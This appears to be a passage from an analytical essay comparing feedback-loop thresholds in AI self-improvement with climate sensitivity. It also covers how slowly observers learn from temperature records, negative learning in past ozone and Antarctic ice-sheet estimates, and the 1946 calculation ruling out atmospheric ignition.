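The technologist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he says the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an *s* of 0.1 to 0.2. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he attributes this weakness to diminishing returns at every step of AI research, and says full automation would not remove them. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but they differ greatly on how far below. That gap is hard to narrow while so much depends on a self-reported productivity figure.

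Evidence that AI is already speeding up research also does not show which side of the threshold the feedback loop is on. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess, in a report on Anthropic, that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. AI could have caused that share of the acceleration with the loop on either side of the threshold.

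### How far the climate mathematics applies

Below the threshold, the gain formula carries over almost exactly, though it describes the speed of progress rather than its final level. If researchers and computing power grow steadily and the elasticities stay constant, the long-run growth rate is *g* = *g*₀ + *sg*, where *g*₀ comes from outside the loop and *sg* comes from the loop itself. Solving for *g* gives *g* = *g*₀/(1 − *s*). Values of 0.28, 0.56 and 0.84 for *s* make *g* 1.4, 2.3 and 6.3 times as large as *g*₀. Symmetric uncertainty about the strength of the loop therefore produces skewed uncertainty about the pace of AI progress, as it does for warming.

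Scientists can dismiss a runaway climate on physical grounds, and they have evidence from past climates against values close to the threshold. For AI, nobody has comparable grounds for excluding an *s* above 1. Crossing the threshold would not bring infinite progress, however. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, and training and testing a new system takes time.

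*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) quantifies this delay. It measures the strength of the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, which compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. If this number is 1.2 and each development cycle takes six months, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much money and computing power a company adds. The number may also fall below 1 again as the easier discoveries run out. As a simple example of such a limit, Cunningham and colleagues note that AI can at most double the efficiency of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum.

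Burtsev's model also shows why an observer could fail to notice the threshold being crossed. Just above the threshold, amplification is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress, while heavy spending can produce rapid progress well below it. Measuring each company separately might not be enough to detect the crossing. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and 0.5 from the other's published results and tools. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.1.

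The formula also doesn't specify which kind of progress would speed up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms whose results are easy to check, from the broad ones that matter across the economy. Progress on narrow capabilities could accelerate without faster progress on broad ones. Warming causes harm fairly directly, whereas the danger from faster AI research depends on what the resulting systems can do and how people control them.

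For anyone hoping to learn the answer by waiting, the largest difference between climate and AI is that the strength of the AI feedback loop may change with each generation of models. The climate feedbacks that Charney's group tried to estimate in 1979 are largely the ones scientists study now, so four decades of evidence could accumulate on one question. With AI, the loop could already have crossed the threshold since an accurate measurement was made last year. Some gaps in knowledge about AI are easier to fill than those about clouds, though. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, but the companies know the figure and could publish it.

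## How long it would take to learn climate sensitivity from temperature records

A government that plans to adjust its climate policy as warming appears needs to know how soon it could detect a high climate sensitivity from the temperature record. Economists and climate scientists have tried to estimate this by simulating an observer who tracks the warming.

### One noisy observation a year

In the economists' simulations, an imaginary planner sets the world's emissions each year and observes the average temperature. Accumulated emissions warm the planet, but random weather also affects the temperature, so a hot year could mean that the climate is sensitive or could just be chance. The planner updates their beliefs about climate sensitivity by Bayes' rule before setting the next year's emissions. The researchers chose the true sensitivity themselves, so they can count the years until the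 planner's beliefs pass a test for having learned it.

The version in Kelly and Tan's 2013 working paper is simple enough to write out:

*T* (this year) = *b* × *T* (last year) + 0.97 × *D* + weather

*T* is the warming since preindustrial times in °C, and *D* is the number of times greenhouse gases have doubled since then. The planner doesn't know *b*, the share of one year's warming that persists into the next. If the gases doubled once and stayed at that level, warming would settle at 0.97 / (1 − *b*) °C. Kelly and Tan gave *b* the distribution that Roe and Baker used for the feedback factor, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the planner starts with a central estimate of 2.8 °C and the same fat tail above it.

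Weather has a standard deviation of 0.11 °C in this model, so a year at *T* °C of warming adds (*T*/0.11)² to the precision of the planner's estimate of *b*. The prior has a precision of 59. A year at 1 °C of warming adds 83, and a year at 0.5 °C adds 21.

Cutting emissions also weakens the signal, because less warming provides less evidence about climate sensitivity. Kelly and Tan credit an earlier paper by Kelly and Kolstad with proving that stricter climate policy slows learning. The effect is small, though. When Kelly and Tan made their planner care more about the future, its initial emissions fell by about 40%. After five years, the planner still assigned a 1.4% probability to a sensitivity above 4.26 °C, instead of 1.3%.

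Cutting emissions can even speed up learning for someone who doubts that emissions cause warming at all. Van Wijnbergen and Willems point out that at some level of emissions, a natural warming trend and a human-caused one would raise the temperature by the same amount each year, so no one could tell them apart from the temperature record. With a large cut, the two explanations predict different temperatures, and the first effects would be visible after about ten years.

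### When more than one quantity is unknown

Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, studied a planner who did not know the heat capacity of the ocean, which determines how quickly the planet warms. Using hypothesis tests to decide when the planner had learned it, they found that learning took about 90 years.

That planner had only one unknown to learn. In *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, Leach (2004) made two quantities uncertain, corresponding to *b* and the 0.97 in Kelly and Tan's equation, and found that learning might then take thousands of years. His criterion for learning was strict. According to Kelly and Tan's description of the 2007 journal version, the planner had to reject, with 95% confidence, values just 5% above and below the true one.

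When a second number is unknown as well as *b*, very different climate sensitivities can fit the same temperatures. Suppose last year's warming was 1 °C and greenhouse gases have gone through half a doubling. The expected warming this year is about 1.13 °C whether *b* is 0.65 and the other number is 0.97, or *b* is 0.9 and the other number is 0.47. But the first pair implies a sensitivity of 2.8 °C and the second 4.7 °C. As long as *T* and *D* keep rising in proportion, we can't use data from later years to distinguish the two pairs either.

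Data other than temperature can speed up learning. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (*Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, 2008) measured learning by how much the posterior for climate sensitivity narrowed, without setting a single threshold for success. They found that it narrowed more slowly when the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat was also uncertain, unless the observer had additional data, such as sea level. Seawater expands as it warms, so sea level is separate evidence of how much heat the ocean has absorbed.

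### Ruling out the worst values first

Kelly and Tan argue that a planner may not need the exact value of climate sensitivity, which these results suggest is unlikely to be learned in time to be useful. They calculate separate times for full and partial learning. Full learning means rejecting values 5% above or below the true value with 95% confidence, similar to Leach's test. Partial learning means rejecting, with 99% or 99.9% confidence, any sensitivity more than 1.5 °C above the planner's current average estimate. At the start, this boundary is 4.26 °C, and the planner gives about a 17% chance to values above it.

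| True sensitivity (°C) | Years to partial learning (99.9% confidence) | Years to full learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 57 |
| 2.76 | 7 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 | 106 |

Partial learning is quick because the planet would already be warming faster if climate sensitivity were very high, so each ordinary year is evidence against extreme values. The planner can therefore learn that a climate disaster is unlikely without seeing one, although economists had often assumed that learning about extreme values must be slow because such disasters are rare.

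The working paper gives inconsistent figures for the average time to partial learning, where each possible true value of climate sensitivity is weighted by how likely the planner considers it. The introduction gives about 17 years at 99.9% confidence. The table of results gives 9 years at 99% confidence and 15 at 99.9%, or 16 and 24 when the model includes an ocean layer. For full learning, the text gives an average of 80 years and the table gives 85, or 111 with the ocean layer. The abstract of the 2015 published version gives no number of years, but says that overall learning is slow while the mass of the fat tail shrinks quickly, a process it calls "tail learning". The contrast between decades for partial learning and most of a century for full learning is therefore safer to rely on than any single figure.

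The averages also hide the most important cases, those in which the true sensitivity is very high. Even partial learning can then take 90 years or more. One reason is that if the true sensitivity is 2.76 °C, the planner only has to distinguish a *b* of 0.65 from one of 0.77, whereas at 5 °C the planner has to distinguish 0.81 from 0.85. That takes nearly eight times as much information, although each year of data is also more informative on a hotter planet. Completing partial learning can also mean discovering that the climate is dangerous. The boundary moves up with the planner's estimate, so a planner who completes partial learning in a 5 °C world has ruled out only values above about 6.5 °C.

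### How much precaution partial learning replaces

Kelly and Tan then calculated how the prospect of learning should affect emissions today. A planner who knew that sensitivity was 2.76 °C would keep emissions on a baseline path. An uncertain planner who could never learn would start with emissions 38% below that path, as insurance against the fat tail, while one who expected to learn would start only 19% below it. Expecting to learn also lowers the extra carbon tax that this insurance justifies from about $23 to $9 a ton. The 38% figure also appears in the published abstract, along with the finding that learning reduces the insurance by about half.

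The insurance is also temporary. With a true value of 2.76 °C, the learning planner is within about 1% of the fully informed path after 16 years, even though learning the exact value takes almost another 50. This makes partial learning the strongest reply to pessimism about waiting. On this view, governments can stop paying for the insurance long before scientists agree on the exact sensitivity, which may take a century, because the insurance was against very high sensitivity.

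This reply concerns how much to cut emissions now, however, and doesn't justify doing nothing. A 19% cut is still substantial, in line with the consensus in *Learning and climate change* against postponing cuts. How much learning reduces the initial cut also depends on how much the planner cares about the future. When Kelly and Tan lowered the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare from 5% to 3% a year, the initial cut was 47% without learning and 36% with it, a reduction of only about a quarter.

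The planner in the model can also correct early mistakes. If the true sensitivity is 5 °C, a fully informed planner would cut emissions by 52% immediately, far more than the learning planner does. The learning planner catches up after about 17 years, then emits slightly less than the informed planner until 2270 to make up for the early excess. This is possible because the model has no tipping points or irreversible damage. Kelly and Tan acknowledge that if it did, learning would reduce the insurance by less, since the planner might not be able to undo the early emissions.

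Other economists disagree about how much learning should change policy. In *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, Hwang, Reynès and Tol also found that a planner who can learn makes less effort to cut emissions, and that learning reduces this effort more when the tail matters more. In *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Karp and Zhang (2001) let the planner learn about the damage from warming instead, and found that the possibility of learning hardly affected the best level of emissions. Leach found that the planner's average estimate affected policy but the uncertainty around it did not, which would mean that few emissions cuts serve as insurance that learning could replace.

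### Why real learning has been slower

Kelly and Tan's simulation starts in 2005, so we can compare its early years with what happened. If the true sensitivity is 2.76 °C, the simulated planner's probability that it exceeds 4.26 °C falls to 1.3% by 2010 and 0.02% by 2015. Scientists have learned far less from the actual temperature record, which has still not meaningfully constrained high values of climate sensitivity, according to *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025).

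The comparison is not a strict test, because nobody knows the true sensitivity and learning takes longer if it is high. But the simulated planner has big advantages over real scientists. It knows exactly how strongly greenhouse gases heat the planet, and its climate has no aerosols to hide part of that heating. The simulated climate also responds quickly. When *b* is 0.65, the temperature covers almost three-quarters of the distance to its final level in three years, so current warming is a good guide to eventual warming. This is why one year at 1 °C can provide more information than the prior, which summarised the spread of the main climate models.

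The deep ocean makes the real climate respond much more slowly. *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* simulated an observer who uses both surface temperature and the heat absorbed by the ocean. By 2030 that observer could tell whether sensitivity was 1.5 or 3 °C. Deciding between 3 and 4.5 °C took until 2040, and deciding between 4.5 and 6 °C took until 2065. High sensitivities took longest to learn because the ocean then responds more slowly. Even these dates assume that measurements cover the whole ocean.

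Bauer and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They modeled the climate as a surface layer that adjusts in about 10 years and a deep ocean that takes about 200. Unlike earlier researchers, they treated both the deep ocean's heat capacity and the heating from carbon dioxide as uncertain. They then generated artificial observations from 2020 onwards under a moderate emissions scenario.

With a true sensitivity of 3 °C, observations up to 2050 narrowed the 5–95% range for sensitivity by 42%. With low true values, the observer had a good estimate by 2100, with a range only 1.2 °C wide. But with a true value of about 5 °C, the central estimate was still off by 16% in 2100, and the range was 2.9 °C wide. Across the true values tested, the range in 2050 was between 40% and 109% of its original width, so in the worst case the observer was slightly less certain after thirty years of good data.

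The deep ocean explains the difference. It contributes about 42% of the eventual warming when sensitivity is low and 56% when it is high, but most of its contribution arrives after this century. A larger share of the evidence therefore comes late when sensitivity is high. This weakens Kelly and Tan's argument, which gives slow learning little weight because high sensitivities are unlikely. Those unlikely cases are the reason for buying the insurance, so we can infer little from a short average learning time about whether a government would get the warning when it most needed it.

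Bauer and colleagues were more optimistic about learning how much warming to expect this century. If the true sensitivity was 3 °C, observations to 2050 narrowed the 5–95% range for warming in 2100 from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C. By 2100, their estimates of the transient climate response were within 1.5% of the true value, however high it was. People could therefore learn much from temperature records about warming this century while the danger to later centuries stayed uncertain.

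All of these learning times assume that the observer's model is right. Kelly and Tan's planner, for example, interprets the temperatures with the same equation that produced them. Suppose instead that the true sensitivity is 5 °C, but aerosols missing from the planner's equation cancel 30% of the greenhouse heating. At 1 °C of warming and half a doubling of greenhouse gases, the planner would then infer a sensitivity of about 2.9 °C. After ten such years, the true value of *b* would be more than four standard deviations from the planner's estimate. The planner would consider partial learning complete and relax the precautions. In *Negative learning and global environmental change*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) found that errant decisions of this kind could cause large losses of welfare.

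## Ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet: estimates that moved away from the truth

Scientists have made the same kind of mistake as the planner. Between 1979 and 1984, the leading American estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose fell by at least three-quarters, but in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists also became less worried about the West Antarctic ice sheet during the 1990s, until an Antarctic ice shelf broke up over a few weeks. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster treat both episodes as cases of negative learning.

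### How the ozone estimates fell

The ozone layer, in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The reactions that destroy ozone don't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina predicted an ozone loss of 7 to 13% over the next hundred years, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992).

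The US National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the question four times in eight years. Its 1976 report supported the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978 anyway. The academy's next panel more than doubled the estimate of ozone loss and expected half of the loss within thirty years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) notes that, according to a British government report, scientists understood too little for such figures to mean much.

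| Year | Estimate by | Predicted loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland and Molina | 7–13% |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% |
| 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5–9% |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because emissions had changed in the meantime. The *Electronic Supplementary Material* attributes the low figure of 1984 both to lower emissions and to models in which ozone was less sensitive to chlorine than in earlier ones. That figure was for the eventual loss if the world kept emitting CFCs at the 1980 rate, and scientists understood that renewed growth in emissions would raise it. The lower sensitivity, however, was a mistake about the chemistry.

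### Better numbers in an incomplete model

At any moment, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. The predicted ozone loss therefore depends on how quickly some reactions bind chlorine and others free it. If chlorine is free 1% of the time instead of 2%, it destroys roughly half as much ozone.

Predictions of ozone loss changed throughout the period as laboratories published new measurements of the speeds of these reactions. The predictions depended heavily on the amount of hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. In the late 1970s, a new measurement implied more hydroxyl than chemists had assumed, which raised the predicted loss. In the early 1980s, new rates for the reactions that remove hydroxyl implied less of it, so more chlorine stayed in hydrogen chloride in the models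 and the predicted loss fell.

These measurements were real progress, since they reduced the uncertainty about reactions between gases. But nearly all the models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had assumed years earlier were too slow to matter.

Over Antarctica these reactions are very fast. The winter stratosphere there is so cold that thin clouds form, and the two harmless compounds react with each other on the cloud particles. This releases chlorine gas, which the returning spring sunlight splits into chlorine atoms. It also leaves nitric acid in the particles, removing nitrogen that would otherwise help bind the chlorine again. RealClimate (2008) describes these surface reactions as very efficient at destroying ozone. Because it left out these reactions, a model that kept more chlorine in the two compounds predicted less damage, even though the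 reactions release chlorine from those compounds.

In October 1984 a British group under Joe Farman detected a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica during the southern spring, according to a second chronology from NJIT. The group published its finding in May 1985, and NASA satellite images confirmed it that August. In June 1986 two research groups proposed the explanation involving clouds, and observations in 1987 confirmed that chlorine and related chemicals were responsible. Solomon (1999) says that the discovery "radically altered" the earlier picture based on gases, and that surface reactions also matter in air much warmer than Antarctica's.

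Ozone at middle latitudes, where most people live, is a fairer test of the 1984 estimate than the hole, because the estimate was for total ozone and not for one continent in one season. Models with gas reactions alone predicted much smaller losses there between 1980 and 1990 than instruments recorded, in all seasons and both hemispheres, according to an assessment hosted by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Models that added surface reactions reproduced most of the northern loss in summer but only about half of it in winter, so they were still incomplete.

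Governments phased out CFCs, so nobody will observe the eventual loss under constant 1980 emissions, and we can't check whether the 1979 figure of 16.5% was correct. We can say only that the chemistry behind the low estimates made the ozone layer look safer than it was, and that scientists became more confident in that chemistry as their measurements improved.

### What governments did with the low estimates

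By 1984 the danger from CFCs seemed to have become a "non-issue", as the Los Angeles Times (1986) put it. Consumer boycotts and early substitution had cut production sharply by 1976. Observers had seen signs of a decline in ozone above 35 km but none in the total amount overhead, and nobody knew when a decline in the total might become visible. According to the *Electronic Supplementary Material*, all this supported the strategy of waiting and learning that many governments adopted. Governments were also reluctant to act because industry opposed regulation, the cost of substitutes was uncertain, and several governments, particularly the American one, disliked regulation in general.

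In March 1985 negotiators signed the Vienna Convention, which called for more research and the exchange of information, but failed to agree on worldwide limits. Farman's group had detected the ozone hole five months before the signing and published the finding two months after it.

Countries agreed to the limits in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Some historians consider the ozone hole a key factor in that agreement, while others, including Benedick and Parson, do not. The order of events fits either view. The United States proposed a 95% cut in December 1986, after the hole was discovered but before scientists had confirmed its cause. But CFC production was also growing again by then, and the *Los Angeles Times* had reported a forecast that continued growth could destroy up to 60% of the ozone by the middle of the 21st century. DuPont, a major manufacturer, had called for worldwide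 production limits in September 1986. The hole had a clearer influence on the stricter agreements that followed the Protocol.

The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for evidence. If Benedick and Parson are right, governments were able to act on rising emissions and a growing scientific consensus, without a dramatic surprise, whereas the other historians' account implies that the protocol depended on a surprise that happened to be visible while most of the damage was still avoidable. In *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), Paul Crutzen and Michael Oppenheimer accept that the ozone story is usually told as a success for science in policy, but they use it to show that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, particularly when observations are few and models are simple.

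### The West Antarctic ice sheet

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. Much of it rests on rock below sea level, where warmer ocean water can reach its edges. Reports from the 1960s to the early 1980s listed the melting of polar ice sheets prominently among the dangers of warming. Around 1990, scientists began to judge the West Antarctic ice less vulnerable, and the IPCC's first two reports reflected this. The *Electronic Supplementary Material* suggests that the lower estimates may have made some policymakers feel less urgency, but adds that nobody has examined this in detail.

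The reassurance came largely from models that were based on little data and left out some of the processes that appear to govern how the ice moves. The omission became clear in 2002, when a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula north of the main ice sheet, disintegrated between 31 January and 5 March. An ice shelf floats, so its collapse adds almost nothing to sea level directly. But it holds back the glaciers behind it, and after the collapse those glaciers flowed into the sea faster. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the rapid collapse or the glaciers' loss of support.

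The IPCC had to decide how to treat this ice loss in its 2007 report. Its 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, describes how the IPCC considered presenting rougher estimates of the ice loss or labelling its figures a probable lower bound. Instead, it calculated what it could, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and assumed that the flow of the ice sheets would stay about the same. This gave a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The IPCC reported "no consensus" on Antarctica's longer-term future.

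In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected that the emphasis on agreement drew attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. The projected range of sea-level rise for this century was narrower than in 2001, and its upper end was lower, just as observations were showing that the models lacked an important process. The underlying chapters explained the limitations, but the caveats were often cryptic or missing in the summary that policymakers read, according to the extract in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*. Soon after the IPCC report, individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres. Several IPCC authors later told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available.

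### Doubts about the highest projections

The IPCC's 2021 assessment, still its latest, allowed for more sea level rise from the ice sheets. For very high emissions, the IPCC put the likely total rise by 2100 at 63 to 101 cm, but said it could not rule out almost 2 metres because of deep uncertainty about the ice.

The highest projections depend heavily on one proposed process. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard suggested that once ice shelves are gone, the tallest coastal ice cliffs would collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. In their model, Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Other glaciologists have questioned this. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three models to simulate the Thwaites Glacier, one of the most worrying in West Antarctica, and found that it would probably not begin such a runaway collapse this century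 even if it lost its ice shelf. The glacier can also retreat in other ways, so they did not conclude that it was safe.

The longer-term danger remains. The Antarctic Environments Portal, which summarises research for policymakers, says that less than 2 °C of global warming could trigger unstoppable loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. It also calls the stability of Antarctic ice the wild card in estimates of future sea level.

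The ice sheet is a weaker example of negative learning than ozone depletion. The reassuring estimates of the 1990s came from models that were wrong about how quickly ice can respond. Whether the estimates themselves were wrong depends on how much ice West Antarctica loses, which nobody will know for decades. If the most alarming projections prove too high, scientists will have first underestimated the loss and then overestimated it.

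### A simulation of learning from the wrong model

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster wanted to see what such an error could do to decisions. They used DICE, a standard model of the world economy and the climate, in which a planner chooses how much to cut emissions. They then added a process to the climate that the planner doesn't know about. It begins once warming passes 1 °C above the preindustrial level and reaches full strength over three decades. From then on, the true heating *H* differs from the heating *K* that the planner's model contains:

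*H* (this decade) = *K* (this decade) + *a* × *H* (last decade)

If *K* stays constant, *H* settles at *K* / (1 − *a*). In the main case, *a* is 0.3, and the missing feedback eventually makes the warming about 40% larger. In the other case, *a* is −0.5, and the warming ends up about 30% smaller. The *Electronic Supplementary Material* gives an unknown effect of air pollution on clouds as an example of what this could represent.

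The planner observes the temperature each decade from 2000 to 2040 and updates its beliefs about climate sensitivity by Bayes' rule. When the missing feedback adds warming, the planner can explain the higher-than-expected temperatures only by raising its estimate of sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 1.5, 3 or 5 °C, its beliefs narrow to a range that is too high. This doesn't happen when the true value is 8 °C, because the planner initially considered such a value very unlikely. With more data, it would probably have overestimated sensitivity in that case too.

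The planner overestimates sensitivity but underestimates future warming, because its model is missing a feedback that starts at a threshold and builds on earlier heating. No change in sensitivity can imitate that feedback exactly. Suppose the true sensitivity is 3 °C, but with the extra feedback at full strength, doubled carbon dioxide would eventually cause about 4.2 °C of warming. A planner who has settled on 3.6 °C would then have too high an estimate of sensitivity and still forecast too little warming.

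The forecasts improve over time by one measure but worsen by another. The researchers compared forecasts of the temperature in 2150 made in 2000, 2040 and 2080. These improved, though slowly for the size of the errors. But the forecast made in 2080 covers only 70 years, while the one made in 2000 covers 150. When each forecast was for exactly 100 years ahead, the errors grew from 2000 to 2040 and again to 2080, despite the extra observations. This second comparison is a fairer test of whether the planner understands the climate better.

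To work out the cost, they model a planner that follows one emissions policy until 2040, switches to another based on what it has learned, and discovers the truth in 2100. It cuts emissions too little compared with a planner that knew about the feedback from the start. The expected loss is $1.1 trillion in the present value of consumption, in 1995 dollars.

When the missing feedback is cooling, the planner underestimates sensitivity, expects too much warming and cuts emissions too much. The expected loss is only $10 billion, about a hundredth as large, because the gains and losses at different sensitivities mostly cancel out. The extra cuts are most wasteful when sensitivity is 1.5 °C. At 8 °C they leave the world better off, presumably because a planner hedging between several values would otherwise prepare too little for one so high.

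The warming feedback is the larger of the two, but that explains only a small part of the hundredfold difference. In this model, missing a process that adds to the danger costs far more than missing one that reduces it. The exact sums are less reliable, because they depend on the discount rate and on the assumption that the planner discovers its mistake in 2100. They also leave out sudden collapse, since damage in DICE increases smoothly with temperature.

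### Advice for scientific assessments

Much of this group's advice is about how scientists report what they know. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed the IPCC to explore uncertainty fully more than they needed it to agree. When models lack a known process, assessors can still use past observations or ask experts for their own probabilities. Oppenheimer and colleagues also recommended short reports on particular dangers, such as the ice sheets, by small groups and perhaps by competing teams. They recommended full assessments no more than once a decade.

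Competing teams would probably have helped with ozone. A few scientists were already concerned about surface reactions before 1985, but the assessments played this down. A team assigned to list what the models omitted might have put those reactions near the top. It could not have estimated how much ozone they would destroy, because researchers began studying their rates seriously only after the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments would have had a warning with no estimate of the ozone loss, and such warnings are easier to ignore.

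*Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues, 2011) found that the experts who assessed ozone depletion and the ice sheet described uncertainty about a model's parameters fairly well. They had much more trouble with errors in the model's structure, and sometimes avoided the subject. The paper recommends better ways of showing where experts disagree.

Another remedy is to widen today's ranges by as much as past errors suggest. The *Electronic Supplementary Material* cites work by Shlyakhter, who used the history of errors in physics, like those Henrion and Fischhoff documented, to correct for overconfidence about environmental risks. This correction would have widened the 1984 range for ozone but left the central estimate unchanged, so a government that planned for the central estimate would still have waited.

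None of this helps much if scientists hesitate to report alarming possibilities. Brysse and colleagues think they do, and call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, after finding high levels of a chlorine compound there. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected, too few cloud particles formed, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A comparable hole opened over the Arctic in 2011.

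Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers in 2009 that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC published. Interviews like this cannot establish how common such understatement is. If it is common, competing teams could share it, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Are these cases picked in hindsight?

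A sceptic can object that anyone who searches the history of science for estimates that moved away from the truth will find some. To know how worried to be, we would need to know what share of all important revised estimates moved that way, and nobody in this literature has counted. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the climate projections they reviewed are a small share of the total, and some of those erred in the opposite direction. For example, the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred.

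The *Electronic Supplementary Material* lists successes as well as spectacular failures. Forecasts made since the late 1950s predicted the world's population in 2000 reasonably well, and forecasts of energy use over a decade or so have been accurate when conditions changed gradually. But in the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission's most conservative outlook overestimated the country's nuclear capacity in 2000 by a factor of more than eight. These examples show that both kinds of learning happen, but not how often.

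The objection succeeds against any claim that new evidence usually misleads. Someone who knew only that the ozone estimate had fallen in 1984 would have had no good reason to think the true figure was higher. But Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster need to show only that an estimate can fall because the model behind it is incomplete, and the ozone case shows this.

Their cases also share features that were visible at the time. Observations were sparse, especially where the surprise later occurred, and the models left out processes that some scientists already suspected might matter. Many models with these features may have turned out to be right, so the features cannot be used to predict an error, but a government can ask about them before it relaxes a precaution. In 1984 it could have asked whether the estimate of ozone loss had fallen because someone had looked for the damage and not found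 it, or because someone had changed the numbers in a model. The estimate had fallen mostly because of changes to the models, and there was little polar data to check them against.

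## Catastrophe questions that theory settled and questions that stayed open

Chemists had poor grounds for worrying less about ozone in 1984, but scientists can sometimes rule out a catastrophe without waiting to see whether it happens. Physicists did this for two accidents that might have destroyed the planet: a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere and a particle collider making a dangerous black hole. Astronomers have nearly settled whether a large asteroid is about to hit the Earth, but climate scientists still disagree about nuclear winter after more than forty years.

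### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, considered whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against such a spreading reaction in 1946, a year after the first test.

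The three physicists compared the rate at which fusing nuclei release energy with the rate at which hot electrons radiate it away. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes, so the reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the electrons lose it. They concluded that the losses are larger at every temperature, according to the extract in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

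Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch, which gives each a target area of 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area for nuclei), and that all the energy released stays in the air nearby. Even then, the ratio of energy losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, never fell below about 1.6. It reached that minimum just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion °C, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that point.

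The safety factor of 1.6 was calculated using assumptions that exaggerate the danger. When physicists fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, the target area peaked at about an eighth of a barn. If nitrogen nuclei reacted with each other no more readily than that, the safety factor would be roughly 25.

The report still did not rule out a remote chance that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. That is about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

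The best-known number in this story, three in a million, has no clear origin. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above that, and that the chance turned out to be slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 analysis contains no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the bomb project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought no probability was appropriate, because a bomb could not plausibly create the conditions for such a catastrophe.

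### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Eight years after that report, bomb designers made a serious error about fusion. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

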